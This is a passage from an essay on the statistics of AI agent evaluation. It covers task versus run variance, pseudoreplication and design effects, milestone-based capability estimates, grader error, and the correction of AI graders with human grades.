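Both of the larger designs use 20 outputs per system, but adding 15 new tasks raises the coefficient far more than adding 15 repeats. Even unlimited runs of the same five tasks would raise it only to 1/(1 + 3/5), or about 0.63. The five-task design is even weaker for a rate claim. If task difficulty had a variance of 4, running five tasks once each would give a dependability coefficient of 0.36.

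The advantage of new tasks does not depend on these particular numbers. If the total number of outputs, nm, is fixed, the run-to-run term stays the same, while the system-by-task term shrinks as the number of tasks, n, grows. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for estimating one agent's success rate in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. In their example, tasks contribute five times as much variance as runs, so spreading 400 outputs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

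Repeating runs is more useful than adding tasks when the claim is only about the tasks already in the test. A company might want an agent for the same five reports every month. Being especially good at those five is then a real advantage, so the system-by-task variance counts as a true difference between systems, not as error. In the example, the variance worth measuring becomes 1 + 3/5 = 1.6, and the coefficient is 0.80 with one run per task and 0.94 with four.

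Repeating runs on the same tasks can also make sense when new tasks are expensive to build. If building a task costs c times as much as carrying out and grading a run, the most efficient number of runs per task is about √(c × σ²ᵣ/σ²ₛₜ). With the example's variances, this gives two runs per task when c is 6 and four when c is 24. Repeats are also useful when no more tasks are available, as with the six problems of a Mathematical Olympiad.

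The same formula can include graders. Some graders favour particular systems, perhaps because they like a certain style of writing, and this adds a system-by-grader variance that only more graders can average out. If this variance were 0.5 in the example and one expert graded everything, the coefficient for five tasks run once would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. Adding more tasks could not then raise it above 1/1.5, or 0.67.

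### Pupils, doctors and students of Chinese

Schools faced this problem when they began to supplement multiple-choice tests with practical work. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied generalizability theory to mathematics and science tasks for elementary school pupils. The choice of tasks was the main source of error for both individual pupils and whole schools, and a reliable measure required many tasks. Scores also depended on the method of assessment.

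Medical educators call a similar pattern case specificity. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) described how a doctor's performance on one case is a poor guide to their performance on another. By the formula, an examiner needs 16 cases to reach a coefficient of 0.80 if scores on any two cases have a correlation of 0.2, 36 cases if the correlation is 0.1, and 10 if it is 0.3.

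In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), 30 American college students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two replies to emails, and two trained examiners scored all 120 texts. For the emails, the student-by-task variance was 0.297 and the student-by-examiner variance was 0.054, so students' relative standing depended much more on which email they answered than on who marked it.

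Agreement between graders does not prove that a result is reliable. The two examiners' scores for the same email had an estimated correlation of 0.85, but Song and colleagues found a coefficient of only 0.54 for how well one examiner's score for one email would generalise to other emails and other examiners. Two experts could likewise agree closely about an agent's five reports even if its next five turned out very differently.

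Two stories and two emails were enough for a coefficient of 0.81 when two examiners graded them. With one examiner, it took at least four of each to reach 0.80. Adding a third examiner raised the coefficient very little. These estimates come from only 30 students and two tasks of each type, so the exact numbers are less certain than the pattern.

### Language models as graders

Song and colleagues also had seven language models score the same 120 texts. For two stories and two emails with two graders, the coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the human examiners. The models varied less than the humans in overall strictness but disagreed more about which students were better, and only the second kind of disagreement lowers the coefficient. For emails, adding a second model to one human and one model made the scores less reliable, because weighting all graders equally gave the models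 two thirds of the total weight. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, all well behind current ones, so the gap may have changed.

Evaluators often check an AI grader by asking it to score the same text several times. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how misleading this check can be. Three simulated models grade 120 short texts using four wordings of the instructions, with five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. But the generalizability coefficient for a single score is only 0.74 if the result must hold for other suitable models and wordings. Grading five times with the same model and wording raises it to 0.78. Grading four times, using two models with two wordings each, raises it to 0.88.

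Kishore chose the variances, so the simulation can't show how large they are for real models. Prompts may matter less in practice than in the simulation. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three styles of prompt as a sample from all common ones, and reports that prompts contribute little variance compared with other sources. A high coefficient also doesn't rule out an error that all the graders share. Kishore gave the simulated graders a preference for longer texts, which increased the apparent differences between texts without lowering the coefficient.

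### Measurements on agents

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of short-answer questions that call for web searches and other tools, to separate task variance from run variance. Their main statistic is the share of the variance in one agent's results that comes from differences between questions. This share was 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest of three levels and 0.30 for the older GPT-4o on the hardest, where that model answered 6.6% of questions correctly.

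These shares determine how much it helps to repeat each question. With five questions, running each one four times instead of once would cut the variance of the estimated success rate by 17% for GPT-5 on the easiest level, and by 52% for GPT-4o on the hardest. Running 20 questions once each would cut it by 75% in both cases.

Longer tasks can also give very different results from one run to the next. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of the same agent on 107 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times, so a single run would have given the wrong impression of the other 33.

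In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, and varied its instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and underlying model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times per task. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished within the time limit and others did not. For RNA folding, the figure was 72%. They conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. That advice suits their aim of finding which settings work on these tasks, but five runs per task are weak evidence of whether the same settings would be best on a fifth task.

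Even a large number of outputs may not be enough to distinguish similar agents. *DeltaScience* (2026) tests 11 agent configurations on 65 scientific tasks, with five runs per task, and calculates run-to-run variance separately from the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks. With 325 outputs per configuration, it can tell the two configurations apart in 45 of the 55 possible pairs.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest application of generalizability theory to agents. Its main dataset has nearly 30,000 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. The coefficients for ranking complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across the nine benchmarks. For ranking the models themselves, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because a model that did well with one scaffold often lost its advantage with another.

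More tasks would hardly help with the models. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and even infinitely many similar tasks would raise a benchmark's coefficient by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead raised the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set cost more than $47,000.

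Very few of these results were repeat runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, so the study can't isolate run-to-run variance. It shows how much scaffolds and benchmarks matter, but evaluators can't use it to decide how many times to run each task.

### TasteVal's eight tasks

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the source of a prominent claim about AI research ability, used eight open-ended tasks to test how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The model under test proposes experiments on a machine-learning problem, such as choosing training data for a small language model, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

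The main score is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 10 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 20, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that the model significantly outperforms the expert baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval with a two-level bootstrap, which draws a new sample of tasks and then, for each task drawn, a new sample of the model's six runs. This is much better than treating all the runs as independent, because it accounts for how the result might have differed with another set of tasks. They report that the choice of tasks dominates the uncertainty, since a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. More runs would therefore narrow the interval very little, although they cost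 far less than new tasks. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while two expert attempts at a new task would cost about $18,000.

The TasteVal interval is still probably too narrow, because Opus 5.5 refused one task and left only seven. For an average of seven roughly normal values, a bootstrap interval is about a quarter narrower than a standard t-interval, which allows for uncertainty about the spread when there are so few values. Widening the TasteVal interval to match, on a logarithmic scale, would move its lower end from 1.15 to about 0.9, which means Opus 5.5 might be no more efficient than the expert baseline on tasks of this kind.

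The bootstrap also holds the experts' results fixed, so the interval leaves out chance variation in which experts took part and how well their attempts went. The effect could go in either direction. Two or three other experts might have set a higher standard, but comparing the model's average run with the best human attempt is already demanding.

Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend across models than in any one model's multiplier. They estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Nearly all the models were given the same eight tasks, so a task that happens to suit AI tends to raise all their multipliers and affects the trend less than the individual figures. But using the same tasks doesn't remove a bias that grows over time, for example if newer models improve faster on this kind of task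 than on others.

Resampling the eight tasks cannot show how far the results extend beyond tasks like these. All eight have a clear numerical goal, a problem chosen by someone else, and scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the importance of the clear goal by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal best supports the claim that models are rapidly becoming more efficient at designing experiments for small, well-defined machine-learning problems. It is much weaker evidence about choosing what to study, or about experiments on the scale of a leading laboratory.

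### Where the variance components come from

The main weakness of generalizability theory here is that its formula needs variances that can't be estimated from a handful of outputs. Five reports from one agent give no information about how much scores vary between systems. With only one run per task, it is also impossible to separate variance between tasks from variance between runs of the same task.

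Adding a second agent on the same five tasks still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the worked example, the system-by-task and run-to-run variances add up to 5. Even if the evaluator's estimate of this sum is exactly right, its 95% confidence interval with two agents and five tasks runs from 1.8 to 41, assuming the scores are normally distributed. The coefficient could then be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.74, even if the evaluator knew the system variance exactly. Estimates of grader differences are similarly uncertain in Kishore's simulation, which puts the difference in strictness among three models at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

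The components therefore have to come from a larger study of similar systems, tasks and graders. For agents, the study by Hardy and colleagues is a possible source. Putting their average estimates into their formula gives a coefficient of about 0.29 for ranking models on five tasks from one benchmark, with one scaffold and one run per task. Taking the five tasks from five different benchmarks would raise it to about 0.37. Even with so much data, the estimate of system variance is uncertain enough that the 0.29 could be as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.43.

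Variance components borrowed from other studies can also be wrong for a new one. Most of the tasks behind these figures are far shorter than writing a research report, and the models range widely in ability. If an evaluator compares only the few best models, the system variance will be smaller, and so will the coefficient. Run-to-run variance also changes as models improve. In the study by Mustahsan and colleagues, it made up 70% of the total variance for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions and 37% for GPT-5. An evaluator planning a five-task study should therefore calculate the coefficient under several plausible sets of components. If the study would be reliable only under the most favourable set, it would be better to add tasks or narrow the claim.

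## Counting the parts of a long output as separate observations

Five reports are weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds, and each additional report is expensive. But each report may contain a hundred checkable claims, such as figures, citations or experimental results. Counting claims instead of reports would seem to turn five data points into 500.

Suppose the five reports make 100 claims each, and a checker finds that 100, 95, 90, 70 and 45 of them are correct. In total, 400 of the 500 claims are correct, or 80%. The usual formula, which assumes the claims are independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. But if the claims were independent, a report of 100 claims would rarely score more than 8 points above or below 80%. These five range from 45% to 100%, so something must be affecting whole reports at once.

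### Why parts of one output fail together

An agent usually writes a report from one plan, one reading of the assignment and one codebase. If it misreads a column of data, every claim that depends on that column may be wrong. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an agent that started three training jobs in parallel, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them. The task called for results from 11 random seeds, and all 11 came out as zero, but together they are evidence of only one mistake.

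Ecologists use the term *pseudoreplication* for treating such results as independent. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster in a lake at a depth of one metre or ten. She puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and a significance test finds a difference. The test shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert found this error in 48% of the ecological experiments he reviewed that used significance tests.

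The eight bags are a good way to measure decay at one spot, but it is a mistake to use the variation among them to judge a claim about the whole lake. Similarly, checking 100 claims can measure the accuracy of one report well, but the variation among those claims does not show how much the agent's reports differ.

Schank disputes this criticism in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, arguing that it rests on misunderstandings of statistical independence and hypothesis testing. For long outputs, part of the dispute is empirical, because the harm done by counting parts separately depends on how strongly they are correlated.

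### The design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), measures how alike the parts of one output are, from 0 (no more alike than parts of different outputs) to 1 (identical). Suppose each output has m claims, and each claim's score has variance σ². The variance of the sum of one output's scores contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the output's average:

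(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the total number of claims by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. For n outputs,

effective sample size = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With five reports of 100 claims each and a correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same report, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 500 claims are worth about 16 independent ones. Longer reports would hardly help, because as the number of claims per report grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of reports divided by the correlation, which here is 5/0.3, or about 17.

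| Intraclass correlation | 5 reports of 100 claims | 5 reports of unlimited length | 50 reports of 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | no limit | 500 |
| 0.01 | 251 | 500 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 50 | 263 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 17 | 135 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Depending on the correlation, the five reports are therefore equivalent to between 5 and 500 observations, but five reports are too few to estimate the correlation well. In the example, the estimate is 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.78, assuming normally distributed scores. The effective sample size could therefore be from 6 to 38.

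Larger benchmarks provide some idea of realistic values. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation without requiring an estimate of ρ. To the ordinary squared standard error, they add a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where N is the total number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions i and j within a group. If questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

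Miller compared the two formulas on real results from Anthropic's models. Clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains each mathematics problem in several languages. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios imply within-cluster correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 under the design-effect formula. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

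However, clustered standard errors need many groups to be reliable. For the five reports, Miller's formula gives an interval from 62% to 98%. A safer method is to calculate the percentage of correct claims in each report, then compute a t-interval from the five percentages. This interval runs from 52% to above 100%. All 500 checks go into the percentages, but there are still only five observations.

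Anthropic advises clustering on whatever the evaluator drew at random, such as the passage of text. For an agent's reports, this is usually the task. Runs at the same task can also share causes. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs at a task on continual learning (training a model on new material without losing the old), and in every run the agent proposed a variation on the same method. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such data as nested at several levels and warns that analysts often overlook the nesting.

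### How current evaluations count

ResearchGym contains five research tasks, each built from a recent machine-learning paper with the paper's proposed method removed. For each task, an agent has to invent its own method and test it on several sub-tasks, which are usually different datasets or settings for the same method. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the strongest method supplied with the task in one run out of 15, and completed 26.5% of sub-tasks on average.

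Garikaparthi and colleagues calculate the completion rate for each run, report the mean and standard deviation over the three runs, and then average the five tasks equally. This accounts for the clustering of sub-tasks within runs, which makes a large difference in the task on materials-science text. That task has 12 sub-tasks and a mean completion rate of 27.76% with a standard deviation of 48.15 points, which is consistent with one run completing ten sub-tasks and the other two completing none. Treating the 36 sub-task results as independent would give a standard error of 7 points, while treating each run as one observation gives 28. The ±5.46 reported with the overall average of 26.5% is the standard deviation among the five task averages, not a margin of error for new tasks.

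In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team worked with one of each paper's authors to write a rubric, a tree of requirements that ends in individual pass-or-fail items. Each branch's score is a weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the root is the share of the paper that the agent replicated. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 items in total.

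Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small number but argue that "focusing on the number of papers can be misleading" because agents face thousands of individual requirements. But an agent can pass or fail many of those requirements together. It must supply a script that reruns its experiments, and without one it fails every requirement about running the code or matching the results. In the longest rubric, an agent without the script would fail 1,837 of the 1,963 requirements.

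The main score avoids the worst of this problem by giving each paper equal weight, however long its rubric. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% with a standard error of 0.8 points, calculated from three runs of the whole benchmark. That standard error measures how much the score might change if the agent were run again on the same 20 papers. A claim about other papers must also account for the variation between papers, and the agent's average score per paper ranged from 5% to 41%. Treating each paper as one observation gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. If all 8,316 rubric items were independent and equally important, it would be at most 0.5 points.

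Claude's lead over OpenAI's o1 holds when each paper counts as one observation. Claude had the higher average on 15 of the 20 papers, and its mean lead of 6.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 10.7. Both models are now old, but the example shows that a comparison can still be conclusive when counted by paper.

Claim-by-claim factuality checks raise the same issue. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits each model-written biography into short statements and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of supported statements in each biography, averaged over biographies. It has no built-in margin of error, but an evaluator can calculate one from the spread of the biographies' scores. Pooling all the statements would give long biographies more weight. If a model confused two people with the same name, pooling would also count that one error as dozens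 of unrelated mistakes.

Pooling can change which method appears to work. *CatchBench* (2026) tests methods for spotting capabilities that an AI agent's configuration declares but does not need. In one group of 144 configurations, the typical configuration declares three capabilities and one declares 622. The best method scores only 0.008 above a simple baseline with that one configuration included, and 0.104 above it without that configuration.

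### Multiplying the chances of successive stages

Splitting a task can also help to estimate the chance of a success too rare to observe. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a dangerous task into *milestones* that an agent must pass in order. The evaluator prepares the situation an agent would be in after each milestone, starts several runs from there, and records how often the agent reaches the next one. The estimated chance of full success is the product

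P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × ... × P(Mₖ | M₁, ..., Mₖ₋₁),

where each term is the chance of passing a milestone, given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones.

If a task has two milestones and an agent passes each 5% of the time, it completes the task in one run out of 400. A hundred complete runs would probably contain no successes. Testing each milestone separately a hundred times would give about five successes at each, and multiplying the two success rates would estimate the completion rate with roughly a tenth of the variance of an estimate from the complete runs.

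Phuong and colleagues applied the method to "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unassisted runs at every milestone. Starting from uniform priors, these results gave a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a bound of only about one in 12. The difference comes from assuming that an agent must pass all four milestones separately, and the forty failures are not evidence for that assumption.

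Højmark and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that estimates based on milestones have lower variance but are below the true success rate on many realistic tasks. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. The estimates can be too low because an agent may skip a milestone or complete the stages in another order. On ten test tasks, the estimates were mostly accurate when agents had to follow the prescribed stages. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the method's interval on seven of the ten.

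*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the 40 failures on "Implement paper" to see what they imply about an agent that can keep trying. If all four milestones are equally hard, the highest pass rate compatible with the failures at 97.5% confidence is 8.8%, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025. Suppose an evaluator wants to keep the risk of full success below 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four passes in a row, and the record supports the 1% limit for at least 169 attempts at individual milestones, which a computer-assisted proof raises to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs four passes in total, and the record supports the limit for only 10 attempts.

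Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how a shared cause can make multiplying pass rates give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent passes both milestones of a task whenever some hidden condition holds, such as a badly configured server, and neither otherwise. If the condition holds in 10% of campaigns, separate tests will show a pass rate of 10% at each milestone. Multiplying these gives 1%, but the true chance of passing both is 10%. Their certificates exclude this case by assuming that no history of earlier attempts can raise the chance of passing a milestone above the rate in the tests. They also assume that the prepared situations represent those the agent would reach by itself. The separate tests check neither assumption.

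### Good uses of the parts

Of the 500 claims in the five reports, 400 are correct. If every claim was checked and the checker made no mistakes, that figure describes these reports exactly, with no sampling error. If only some claims can be checked in the time available, a larger random sample from each report makes the description more precise.

Parts can also help show where an agent goes wrong. In PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 35.4% of the requirements for writing code, 1.8% of those for running it and 0.7% of those for matching the paper's results. It evidently struggled to turn code into working experiments. ResearchGym tested a similar diagnosis by giving an agent the main idea of the method it had removed. The agent still did not beat the supplied methods, so ResearchGym concluded that carrying out an idea was a greater obstacle than thinking of one. The main comparison had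 one run per task with this hint, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Finally, scoring the parts separately lets an evaluator give partial credit. No run in PaperBench's main comparison scored above 56%, so a test that counted only complete replications would have given all six models zero. With partial credit, the models' scores ranged from 2.6% to 21.0%. But progress on the early parts of a task may be a poor guide to finishing it. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the writing of code, and o1's scores on the two versions correlated at just 0.48.

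## How errors in grading limit the conclusion

The expert accepted all five reports, which puts a lower limit of 0.48 on the agent's success rate if the expert never makes a mistake. Otherwise, 0.48 is only a lower limit on the *pass rate*, the share of all the agent's reports that this expert would accept. Some of those reports may be bad, so the true success rate could be below 0.48.

### From pass rate to success rate

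Suppose the expert passes 90% of good reports and 30% of bad ones. If a share θ of the agent's reports are good, then good reports that pass make up 0.9θ of the total, and bad reports that pass make up 0.3(1 − θ). Adding them gives

pass rate = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

Even an agent that never writes a good report has a pass rate of 0.3, and each additional percentage point of good reports raises the pass rate by only 0.6 points. Solving for θ gives

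θ = (pass rate − 0.3) / 0.6.

Since θ rises with the pass rate, a lower limit of 0.48 on the pass rate gives a lower limit of (0.48 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.30 on θ. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

This expert would accept 48% of the outputs from an agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks. The agent would get five acceptances out of five in about one study in 40, compared with about one in 400 with a perfect grader.

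Dividing by 0.6 also widens the margin of error. When the pass rate and the success rate are similar, an evaluator needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many reports to estimate the success rate as precisely as with a perfect grader. Five reports graded by this expert therefore give slightly less precision than two graded perfectly.

The result depends heavily on how often the expert passes bad reports. The table assumes that the expert still passes 90% of good ones.

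| Share of bad reports that pass | Lower limit on the success rate after five passes in five |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
| 48% | 0 |

The first limit is above 0.48 because an expert who rejects some good reports is less likely to accept all five. At the other end of the table, if the expert accepts 48% of bad reports, the five acceptances cannot rule out an agent that never succeeds. Evaluators rarely know precisely what share of bad reports the expert accepts. If they gave the expert ten reports known to be bad and three passed, the 95% confidence interval for the share would be 7% to 65%, which covers most of the range in the table.

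The formula also assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent makes the same statistical error in every report, and 30% of experts don't know that it is an error. Any of those experts would pass all five bad reports, so the chance of five acceptances is 30%. If each bad report had a separate 30% chance of passing, the chance of five acceptances would be 0.2%. Having the same expert reread the reports would not reveal the problem, but a second expert with different training might notice it.

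### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how well experts agree about the same research. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's programme chairs and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to both, with at least three reviewers per paper on each committee.

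*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment in 2021, when the conference had 9,122 submissions. The chairs again chose 10% of papers at random, copied each one and randomly divided its reviewers between the two copies. The reviewers did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

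| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 2021 figures count these papers as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. Some authors also put more effort into answering the more favourable set of reviews, which may have affected the results.

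Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers the other committee's reviews, the reviewers said in 48% of responses that the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other's. In some cases, however, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

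The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Showing that an agent writes outstanding papers therefore requires more careful grading than showing that it writes acceptable ones.

Adding reviewers may help less than expected. After adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence attribute half of the variation in the 2014 scores to opinions that other reviewers did not share. If those opinions were independent, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation between the committees was 0.55.

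These experiments measure how often committees disagree, but the correction requires the two error rates. If the committees' mistakes were independent, the 2021 results could have come from reviewers who never accept a bad paper but reject half of the good ones, with 46% of submissions being good. They could also have come from reviewers who never reject a good paper but accept 15% of the bad ones, with only 9% of submissions being good. Every accepted paper would be good in the first case, but only 40% would be in the second. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs outputs of known quality, such as good reports into which somebody has inserted serious errors.

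Better agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by their number of references would be consistent but wrong. When they compared review scores with citations seven years later, they found a significant correlation for rejected papers but not for accepted ones, which suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at choosing between strong ones. Citations are only a rough measure of a paper's influence, though, and an even worse measure of its correctness.

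### Blind reviewers and informed experts

Blind reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, so they cannot mark it down because an AI wrote it. But conference reviewers often have only a few hours for each paper. Kirgis and colleagues add that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, often giving reviewers papers outside their speciality, and that NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to check every line.

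Kirgis and colleagues instead asked researchers who had spent months on the same question to grade the agent's paper. Such experts are much more likely to notice a serious flaw. However, these graders knew that an AI had written the paper and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

The verdict determines which kind of reviewer provides stronger evidence. Suppose a hurried blind reviewer passes 90% of good papers and 30% of bad ones, while a sceptical expert passes 70% and 5%. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is good by the reviewer's pass rate for good papers divided by their pass rate for bad ones, which is 3 for the blind reviewer and 14 for the expert. A rejection divides the odds by 7 if it comes from the blind reviewer, who rejects 70% of bad papers and 10% of good ones, but only by about 3 if it comes from the expert, who rejects 95% and 30%.

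If experts are biased against AI-written work, their rejections of it are weaker evidence than their acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues reported rejections, so this bias would favour their conclusion. They respond that the papers were unambiguously poor and invite other experts to judge them. Giving experts several days with a mixture of unlabelled human and AI papers could also reduce the bias, although an expert might still recognise an agent's style.

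### AI graders that agree with people

Since expert time is expensive, many researchers have a language model grade every output and ask people to grade a small sample. If the two sets of grades agree well, the researchers run ordinary statistical tests on the model's grades as though people had given them.

Arawjo used simulations to show that this can produce many false positives, in which a test reports a difference between two equally good systems. A well-calibrated test at the usual threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time. For scores on a short numerical scale, the false positive rate was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement. It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement lowered the rate, but it could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

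High agreement between an AI grader and people gives little protection against grader bias, because agreement mostly reflects large differences in quality between individual outputs, whereas the test is for a small difference between two averages. If the grader slightly favours one system's longer answers, agreement barely changes. Low random error may even make a misleading result more likely, because the test can then detect the grader's small bias more easily.

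One of Arawjo's examples uses 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained human raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, and its scores did differ significantly (p = 0.0002). Yet on a sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the human raters was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". The models were small or are now old, and newer ones may be less biased, but we couldn't tell from the agreement figure alone.

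### Using human grades to correct an AI grader

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human grades to estimate the AI grader's bias and remove it. In its simplest form,

corrected average = AI average over all outputs + average of (human grade − AI grade) over the outputs that people graded.

Suppose an AI grader passes 78% of 1,000 reports. Experts grade a random sample of 50 and pass 35, while the AI grader passed 40 of the same 50. The AI grader was 10 percentage points too generous on the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 78 − 10 = 68%. The margin of error also includes the uncertainty in the 10-point correction. When Arawjo applied this method to the essays, the false difference between topics was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31).

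A refined version gives the AI grades more or less weight depending on how closely they track the human ones. Its benefit is roughly that of increasing the number of human grades from N_lab to

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)],

where N is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between human and AI grades. If the experts and the AI grader disagreed on seven of the 50 reports, ρ² would be 0.43, and the 50 expert grades would be worth about 84.

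Arawjo recommends using an AI grader only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo also recommends that people grade at least 15 randomly chosen outputs per system, and preferably 30. Anyone adjusting the grader's instructions should use other outputs, because otherwise the sample will understate the grader's bias. Arawjo's software applies the minimum of 15 outputs to human grades as well. The exact cut-off is partly a judgement. It is based on simulations in which false positives were hardest to control at about that size, and on evidence that the correction works badly with very few human grades.

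The method barely helps an evaluator who has only five reports. The gain comes from outputs that only the AI has graded, and if an expert has graded all five, there are none. N_lab then equals N, the term in round brackets is zero, and the effective number of grades is still five. Having the expert grade only two of the five would be worse. Even with a good AI grader, for which ρ² is 0.6, the effective number of grades would be only about three.

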